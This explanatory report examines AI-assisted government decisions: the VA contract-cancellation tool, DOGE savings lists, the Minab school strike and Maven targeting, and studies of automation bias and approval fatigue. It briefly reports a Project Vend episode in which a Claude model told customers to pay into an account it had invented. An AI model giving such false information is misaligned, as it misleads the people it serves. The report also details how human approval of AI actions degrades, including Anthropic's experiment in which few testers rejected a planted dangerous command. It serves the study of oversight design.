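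According to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026), the inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. The 2,210 figure is similar to the "more than 2,000" that the tool flagged, but this may be a coincidence. Not all of the 2,210 are whole contracts. A contract action can be a single order under a larger contract, so one investigator may count three terminations where another counts one.

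*VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found that the terminations generally complied with the requirements. The US government may end a contract "for convenience" whenever that is in its interest, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, so a contracting officer who relies on a misread value can still issue a valid termination. Legal compliance is therefore weak evidence that the department cancelled the right contracts, although it is good evidence that the right official followed the right procedure.

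### Matching each field to the official record

Most of the information Lavingia requested in his first prompt was already in public databases. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen technology contracts at the Treasury, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Software should take the contract number, supplier and value from the official record and use the AI model only for what the record lacks, such as a description of the work.

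If an agency does let a model extract the details, it can compare them with the record one field at a time:

1. The software looks up the contract number. If there is no number, as with the ceiling lifts, it goes no further.
2. It compares the supplier, the dates and the number of the latest amendment. An old amendment number means that the model has read an outdated version.
3. It compares the values. For a $35,000 contract that the model values at $34 million, the ratio is about 970 to 1.
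4. It checks whether the request is to end the whole contract, one order or part of the work, and whether that item is still active.

If any field disagrees, the software holds the action until a named person finds out which source is wrong and corrects it. The contract should keep running while the action is on hold. The VA prompt had the opposite default, since a contract with no information could still end up on the list.

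Comparing values needs care because "value" can mean the most an agency might spend (including optional extra years), what it has committed so far, or what it has paid. The 585 contracts in the VA's March announcement had a total value of about $1.8 billion, but only about $900 million remained after subtracting money already spent. If the model reports the maximum and the record shows commitments, the software will hold valid requests, and staff will soon start approving held requests without checking them. The agency should choose one definition and allow a small tolerance, perhaps 1%.

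GAO tried this kind of matching on DOGE's public list of savings in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). No one has shown that AI produced the list, but it raises the same problem of connecting entries to real contracts. GAO compared it with the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's official contract database at the time. Of 13,476 contracts that DOGE reported as terminated, 3,751 (27.8%) had no contract number or other identifier. GAO matched about half of these, partly because it had downloaded details before DOGE removed them, but 1,856 remained unmatched.

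When GAO matched the contracts against the official database, it also found no termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the reported savings. In one case, DOGE claimed savings of more than $1.7 billion on technology support for military hospitals. DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone after Defense Department officials explained the work, but the entry stayed on the list. DOGE also reported savings of $113 million from 264 property leases, but its own entries for them added up to $53.5 million.

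Outsiders can't always tell why a public list has been corrected. Ten VA contracts, including one for $18.6 million, disappeared from DOGE's list of cancelled contracts in March 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Some cancelled VA contracts disappear from ‘Wall of Receipts’* (2025). DOGE had either listed them by mistake or reinstated them. Readers could tell which if the list kept deleted entries and gave the reason for each deletion.

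Official contract records can also be wrong. State Department officials told GAO that, because of staff cuts at the US Agency for International Development, several thousand terminated contracts had not been updated in the database. The database also does not separate complete terminations from partial ones. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* reports that the Department of Homeland Security partially terminated a contract for headquarters support and then committed another $48 million to the remaining work. Software that treated "terminated" as "finished" would have misclassified that contract. The department's public list of 521 terminations also contained 44 duplicates.

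For a large or important cancellation, the agency should therefore also consult the contracting officer and the people who use the service. This is slow, and the VA has fewer contracting staff to do it. GAO counted 15% fewer in November 2025 than in April.

### Limits by value and by consequence

A value limit sends large actions to a more senior person, but it can fail if the value it checks is wrong. The VA tool's mistake would have been safe in this respect, because a $35,000 contract valued at $34 million would have gone to someone senior. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a $34 million contract read as $35,000 would fall below the limit and could be cancelled without senior review. When two sources disagree about a value, the software should apply the limit to the higher figure while the action is on hold.

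Cheap contracts can also be important. Maintaining a few ceiling lifts costs little, but a failure could injure a patient or a nurse. Agencies should therefore set limits by consequence as well as by value, such as a rule that nobody cancels equipment maintenance without confirmation from the hospital. Homeland Security went further in March 2025 and required its deputy secretary's office to approve every termination, whatever its value, but dropped the rule in April 2026. Such a rule is easy to audit, but a deputy secretary is unlikely to know much about any one contract.

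Batches of contract cancellations need their own limits, because cancellations that are reasonable individually may be unreasonable together. An agency could pause a whole batch if it covers more than, say, 2% of the agency's contracts, or would leave any hospital without a supplier for an essential service.

### What better models would fix

The models Lavingia used were already old in March 2025, and current ones would make far fewer of the same mistakes. They can read a whole contract and its amendments, which should greatly reduce factual errors. They are also less likely to invent a contract number, although looking up the number solves that problem more easily.

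Better models do less to prevent actions on the wrong object, such as the wrong contract. Two contracts with the same supplier may have almost identical text, and only the official record shows which is in force. A well-designed agent with access to that record would check it. Wrong operations often result from an unclear request, so a better model helps if it asks the official to clarify before acting.

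Better models help least with bad totals when the software judges each contract separately, as the VA tool did, because a model given only one value cannot detect that 1,100 of them are identical. An agency could give a current model the whole list and ask what looks wrong. That would probably have caught this case, but a few lines of ordinary code would do so more reliably.

A more capable model will also carry out bad instructions more consistently. If the instruction is to flag contracts for healthcare technology management, a model that follows it will list every such contract. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that deciding which jobs the VA could do in-house requires knowledge of its management and available staff. Someone would still need to give a better model that information.

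Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, provides some of the more informative evidence on purchasing. At one point the model told customers to pay into an account it had invented. By December, newer models had nearly eliminated loss-making weeks, which Anthropic attributed partly to procedures such as making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting. Even so, the shop's agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so the trial is a poor guide to their error rates, but it is better evidence that routine checks remain useful when models improve.

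### What it costs to undo a mistake

Reversing a contract decision costs least in the first few days. In February 2025, before the AI tool existed, the VA suspended hundreds of contract cuts a day after its secretary announced them, according to the Associated Press' *VA pauses billions in cuts lauded by Musk* (2025). ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* reports that some suppliers had already received stop-work orders, which the department then withdrew. An agency that acts on AI recommendations could first issue a stop-work order, which pauses a contract without ending it, and wait a week or two for objections before sending a termination notice.

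After an agency terminates a contract, the supplier can claim its costs so far, a reasonable profit on the work it has done, and the expense of settling with subcontractors and disposing of stock. The supplier generally has a year to submit the claim, so an agency that announces savings on the day it cancels does not yet know how much it has saved. Homeland Security freed $249 million from 438 terminated contracts but later committed another $157 million to them. The net gain was about $92 million, though part of the new money paid for work that continued under partial terminations.

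An agency may be unable to reverse a contract decision if the other party refuses. GAO describes a government tenant that wanted to keep its offices after officials had sent the landlord a termination notice. The landlord would not withdraw the termination, and the government had to sign a new lease at more than $1.5 million extra a year. The government cannot end the new lease for five years, so the mistake will cost at least $7.5 million.

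Replacing a contract can also mean giving up competition. The Air Force cut more than $28 million from a $43.5 million contract for financial modernisation. It then extended the contract by six months and awarded the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without inviting other bids. DOGE still listed over $28 million in savings.

US law gives suppliers more help with a wrong award than with a wrong cancellation. A losing bidder that protests to GAO in time can usually stop work on the new contract, and GAO must decide within 100 days. A supplier whose contract the government ends for convenience can normally claim only money. Grant recipients may do better, as the humanities grants ruling showed, but that ruling took 13 months. Outsiders are less likely to reverse a cancellation than an award, so an agency has more reason to check cancellations beforehand.

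Wrong payment demands can be the most expensive errors, because the government has to find and repay everyone affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used ordinary automation rather than AI, but it shows how a system can identify the right person and still get the facts about them wrong. It spread people's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had declared. A student who had worked only in the summer could appear to have hidden earnings during term and receive a demand to repay benefits.

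In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, which brought the compensation to about 78% of the amount it had wrongly collected.

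## What goes wrong when AI outputs are turned into military targets and plans?

A missile strike can't be undone, unlike a mistakenly cancelled contract, which an agency can usually replace, so the checks have to work before launch. They failed on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when missiles that were almost certainly American destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

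### From a database entry to a strike

A fixed target, such as a barracks or a radar station, starts as a database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official US target database, which gives each of thousands of places a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Each entry has one agency or staff responsible for keeping it current.

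Before a strike, the target goes through several checks:

1. In target development, analysts confirm what the place is and that the law allows an attack on it. US doctrine requires them to use current data from all available sources and not simply to accept an inherited label, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains.
2. In target vetting, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind the target. This step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.
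3. Military lawyers review whether the target is lawful, and planners estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property.
4. A commander decides whether to strike. This is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites.

When targets are chosen well in advance, people check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Image-recognition software can compare old and new satellite pictures, but someone has to notice an anomaly and ask for the comparison.

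### Where Maven comes in

The Maven Smart System can contribute at nearly every stage. The Washington Post reported that during planning for the Iran war it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Anthropic's Claude, which became part of the system in late 2024, quickly scans and summarises documents.

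*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. This is compatible with the Post's account, because a ranked list is not an order to attack. But the ranking can influence which buildings an officer considers.

Maven also affects how many targets a headquarters can handle. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The school was among the more than 1,000 hit on the first day.

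### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school occupied a building that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

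In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier but that the people developing targets did not know about it.

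Accounts differ on what the military thought the building was. The Los Angeles Times describes the entry as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said "factory", and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The answer affects which entry, and which agency, was at fault.

Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed this. If the sources are right, the system should have blocked the use of outdated intelligence instead of only warning about it. Similarly, a purchasing system that refuses an order on an expired contract gives better protection than one that displays a message and lets the user continue.

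Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether the review included the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If the target was vetted, the vetting failed to identify a school that had been open for about a decade.

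On the morning of the strike, teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the attack came at about 10:45, but a teacher and a father who were there said it came after 11:15. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, reports that at least two missiles hit the school, while Just Security reports three. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building nearby, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

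### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. In March, a member of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran said the mission had credible reports supporting the Iranian officials' figure (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran later revised its count downwards, but in July Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* still gave the higher state media figures.

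| Who counted | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials in Geneva, March | Not given | 168 | Al-Monitor |
| Iranian state media, as cited in March | At least 175 | Not given | The Washington Post |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 | Airwars |
| Airwars, record updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 | Airwars |

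The prosecutor said the death toll was 156, including a six-month fetus, and that this replaced an earlier total of 168. Some reports had said 168 children died, so people may have mistaken the total for a count of children as the figure spread.

Airwars identified 157 victims by name from public sources. Another passage in its record gives a minimum of 152, including 117 children, but these figures seem to be left over from an earlier version. The best estimate is about 157 dead, including at least 120 children.

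### The unpublished investigation

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen. In March a preliminary inquiry reportedly blamed outdated targeting data. A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted a version of the report in April, but Central Command kept it.

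In the usual third stage of a damage assessment, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and also said the report needed further work because the failures went back years.

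US Senator Kaine (2026) asked the defense secretary in July why the school had stayed on the target list and who still had to sign off on the report. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

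### Was AI to blame?

Much of the public argument confuses three different claims about AI. The software might have proposed the school as a target, or it might have repeated a wrong label people had entered. It might also have made the campaign so fast that nobody had time to notice the mistake.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI did not propose the school as a target. Albergotti reports that the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

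However, planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an "AI-generated target list" without enough supervision. He also quotes the officials' statement, which is hard to reconcile with that account, and he calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

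More plausibly, software passed on an old error. Just Security argues that if Maven took in the DIA's labels without verifying them, it may have made the mistake seem better supported by analysis than it was. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that "human error" is a misleading description when AI systems filter and rank what the humans see. That is a fair point about responsibility, but a printed list would have repeated the wrong label too. Maven would have made things worse only if its ranking or presentation led people to check less carefully, and no public evidence shows what the reviewers saw on their screens.

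The argument about speed has more support. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the pace and scale of the operation. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the alerts in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review such targets.

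Speed cannot explain why the wrong label survived several reviews between 2019 and the war. The school was also a fixed building, and the US government helped choose the day the war began. If re-checking a fixed target took an analyst an hour, 125 analysts could have re-checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. That seems feasible for a campaign that took weeks to prepare, though Maven may have made it practical to attack so many places at once.

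*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the Kabul strike and a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Both earlier strikes happened before the military had Claude. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades.

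Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, probably gives the most accurate account of how the two explanations fit together. He told O'Connor that mistaken strikes often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which "simply copies current military tasks" can speed up such errors.

On the public evidence, the mistake very likely came from old data, and haste probably removed the last chance to catch it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any AI output changed the result. To find out, investigators would need to establish when the building was added to the target list, who or what proposed it, what Maven displayed about it, and who dismissed the alerts.

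The alerts could also affect individual liability. Just Security doubted that prosecutors could prove a war crime, which requires intent, and thought it would be hard to hold commanders responsible unless someone had specifically warned them. The alerts that CNN later reported come closer to such a warning, but they indicated that the information was old, not that the building was a school. Just Security considers the more realistic charge to be dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law that can rest on negligence.

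### An ageing database and its late replacement

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data the US military used in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

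Connecting the databases might have brought the 2019 note to the planners' attention, but only if the system was designed to act on it, because a busy planner may not read one note among dozens of other comments. A safer system would automatically suspend a target when an analyst reports that it may be a protected site, and would require a named person to resolve the report before anyone can use the target. A mistaken report could delay a legitimate attack, but for a fixed building the delay would usually be tolerable.

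Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with outside sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World reports that the command has made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, and that the system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process.

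Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself. This restriction is sensible, because an AI system that could rewrite target records might introduce new errors. But somebody has to correct the original entry each time Maven finds a conflict. Otherwise the wrong label stays in the database, where another planner or system may use it.

### Checks that share a source

The school passed through several layers of review, but the layers were not independent. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, a lawyer who relies on that entry will conclude that the target is lawful, and a planner estimating collateral damage may assume that no children are inside. The commander then receives a target with a legal review and a low casualty estimate, both based on the same wrong entry.

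Extra reviews add little when every reviewer reads the same record. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records wrongly describe a civilian building as military. If three reviewers each read only the record, all three approve all 10, and adding a fourth reviewer, or an AI model that reads the same database, makes no difference. A check against current imagery that catches 80% of the errors would find eight of the 10. A further check that is independent of the imagery and also catches 80% would leave an average of 0.4 errors.

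Independent checks also raise false alarms. If the imagery check wrongly flags 2% of the 990 correct records, it holds about 20 legitimate targets along with the eight wrong ones. Someone then has to examine about 28 targets, which is far less work than re-examining all 1,000.

A second source is a useful check only if its information is independent of the first. If Google Maps and an intelligence summary both rely on the same old survey, their agreement proves very little. A building's absence from a public map is weak evidence that it is military, because the map may be incomplete. An enemy could also label a missile store as a school. When sources conflict, it therefore makes sense to trigger a human review, as the experts propose, rather than remove the target automatically.

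Old imagery alone may not explain why people missed the school. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, when the school's entrances and painted sports field should have been visible. If the report is right, the reviewers could have caught the error even with the old pictures, and they either did not look closely or trusted the label.

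The no-strike list should have provided a separate check. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date when he was there. Work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre. The cuts removed people who might have added the school, but the school was also missing from the list under earlier leadership.

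### When software proposes the plan

Once a target is chosen, someone has to decide which aircraft, sensors and weapons to use. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for this in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during an operation, work through simulated problems with and without software from several companies. The experimenters compare how quickly they produce plans each way and how many of those plans would work.

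In the second round, the Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The Air Force said the software's error rate was about the same as the humans'.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer with no connection to the AI model, was more cautious about an experiment that year. He said that the software produced ten plans in seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The faults were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that would not work in the weather at the time. An officer skimming ten plans could easily miss a fault like that. Ordinary code could catch many such faults by comparing each plan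 with a table of what every sensor, aircraft and weapon can do.

The third round, which included British and Canadian personnel, had much better results. The Air Force reported that software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took nearly 19 minutes, which a 90% reduction would cut to about two. Only 48% of the plans people made met the same standard.

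The comparison somewhat favours the software, because the 97% comes from the best program, not the average of all of them. The low human score also suggests that the problems were difficult or unfamiliar. Even so, the gap is large, and a good program may well give commanders better plans than a hurried staff would.

At 97%, about nine of 300 options for one problem would still be unworkable. A commander needs only a few good options, so the software should test them and discard most before anyone sees them. The experiments measured whether a plan would work against the simulated targets, but not whether the database described those targets correctly, so a plan to destroy the supposed naval facility in Minab could have scored as valid.

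## How much protection does human approval give?

A commander can refuse to strike a recommended target, and a contracting officer can refuse to end a contract that software has flagged. Requiring their approval protects people only if they notice when a recommendation is wrong. A few experiments have measured how often people notice, and the results range from fairly encouraging to dismal.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

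Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the software gave no alert. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's programming agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. An officer can show automation bias on the first target of the day, while approval fatigue builds up over dozens of approvals.

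People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

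### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from three features of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. Most then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

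Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Few people knew much at the time, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

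In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

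Those percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably a poor measure of distrust of AI. They counted any cadet who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice, and this seems to include cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them.

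The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger, although the cause is unclear. The cadets receive training in AI and in military decisions, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, about what guessing would produce. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

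Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials, against 4.6%), although the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Switching more often would be sensible in an office where the description was true, but a false assurance from a vendor could mislead well-trained officers more than it misleads the public.

Participants in the task also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the recommendation first and may never form her own view. Real approvers could therefore do worse than the participants, but they could also do better, because they may have more than ten seconds and will be accountable for the result.

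### One dangerous command among many

The best recent evidence on approval fatigue comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were harmless.

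Anthropic arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that automatically checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

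Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it wanted to replace most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command would not have damaged anything of theirs. A contracting officer has more reason to read what she signs, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how she would perform. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, though some testers may have reached 50 requests because they clicked quickly from the start.

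By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An agency that introduces frequent approval requests should expect its staff to look for similar ways to avoid them.

### The time to review 1,000 targets

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) warn in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the speed of AI systems leaves people less time for review. If a headquarters has 1,000 targets to review in a day and each takes 30 minutes, the work takes 500 hours. That requires 63 people on eight-hour shifts, with about 21 working at any time.

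The US military could find 63 people, but AI is attractive partly because it reduces the number needed. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps that used Maven with only 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 support staff. If those 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and did nothing else for a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each target.

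Staff can share the reviewing more easily than commanders can share their authority. If four officers can approve strikes and each works 12 hours, they have just under three minutes per target. They will have to rely on their staff's summaries, so their approval can't be much better than the staff's review.

Reviews of fixed targets can start well before the attack. Three people working eight hours a day could complete the same 500 hours of review in three weeks, though more staff would be needed to check for changes just before the attack. A shortage of time therefore explains errors with moving targets better than errors with buildings.

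### Approval times for Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that human approval was often a formality. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, a rate at which one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

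The Israeli military denied this. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that targets were approved in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders but make the approvals no safer, since a careful officer who applies a loose standard will still approve many wrong targets.

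The two accounts are partly compatible. The rules could have required an independent examination, and some officers under pressure could still have completed it in 20 seconds. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file would show how common this was, but the military has not published them.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch 70% of the errors. They stop 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and approve six. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve about 17. The number of errors approved depends just as much on how often the system is wrong. +972's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, and at that rate reviewers who caught 70% of the errors would still approve 30 wrong targets in every 1,000 recommendations.

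A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors might reduce the six missed errors to about two if the first reviewer was just tired, but not if both rely on the same wrong record, as with the school in Minab. An agency should therefore investigate why reviewers miss errors before it hires more of them.

Better software makes fewer errors but can make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 20 to 10, but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of them, so six still get through.

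### What Congress heard

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI now does more to identify and recommend targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but doesn't write laws.

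The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, policy institutes and a university, and none from the Defense Department. One witness was from Human Rights Watch, which had already called in June for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

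The witnesses' warning is consistent with the workload figures and with Anthropic's experiment. The West Point results support the more hopeful view that trained people can resist bad advice when they have formed their own opinion and can see the evidence. A moratorium would also remove AI from cases where it corrects human mistakes. Approval can amount to control only if the officer has time, evidence and a real option to refuse.

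The first two of these appear in a June letter to Congress organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It asks that a person approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That phrase is hard to turn into a rule that software can enforce and commanders will follow.

### Hold the action until someone approves

If an autonomous system acts unless someone objects, it may finish before anyone has read its recommendation. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes reversing this default. The system would wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if no one approved it in that time. This control would sit outside the AI model, like the policy engine in a purchasing system.

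A rule that recommendations lapse unless someone approves them in time works well for contract cancellations, because the contract continues if nobody responds. It also prevents a strike from going ahead when nobody is at the screen. But a countdown can push an officer to approve a target rather than lose it, especially with hundreds more in the queue, so an approval doesn't show that the officer checked the target. A headquarters could look for rushed approvals by counting how many arrive in the last few seconds.

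A minimum review time addresses the opposite problem, approval that comes too quickly. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes at least five seconds for a human decision, with waivers and exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds would stop reflexive clicking, but one person could still approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The 20-second approvals that +972 described would also comply. A longer minimum for fixed targets would be more useful, although an officer could still do something else until the timer ran out.

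### Ask for approval less often

Under Oktenli's proposal, a system could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval, but a person would have to authorise a strike that risked irreversible harm near a protected civilian site. The main benefit is that approvers have more time for the decisions that matter. An official with an hour a day to review 60 requests has one minute for each, but if only the six irreversible ones need her approval, she has ten minutes for each.

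There is some evidence that people consider decisions more carefully when the decisions are fewer and larger. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% is better evidence that users engage with plans than that they catch errors.

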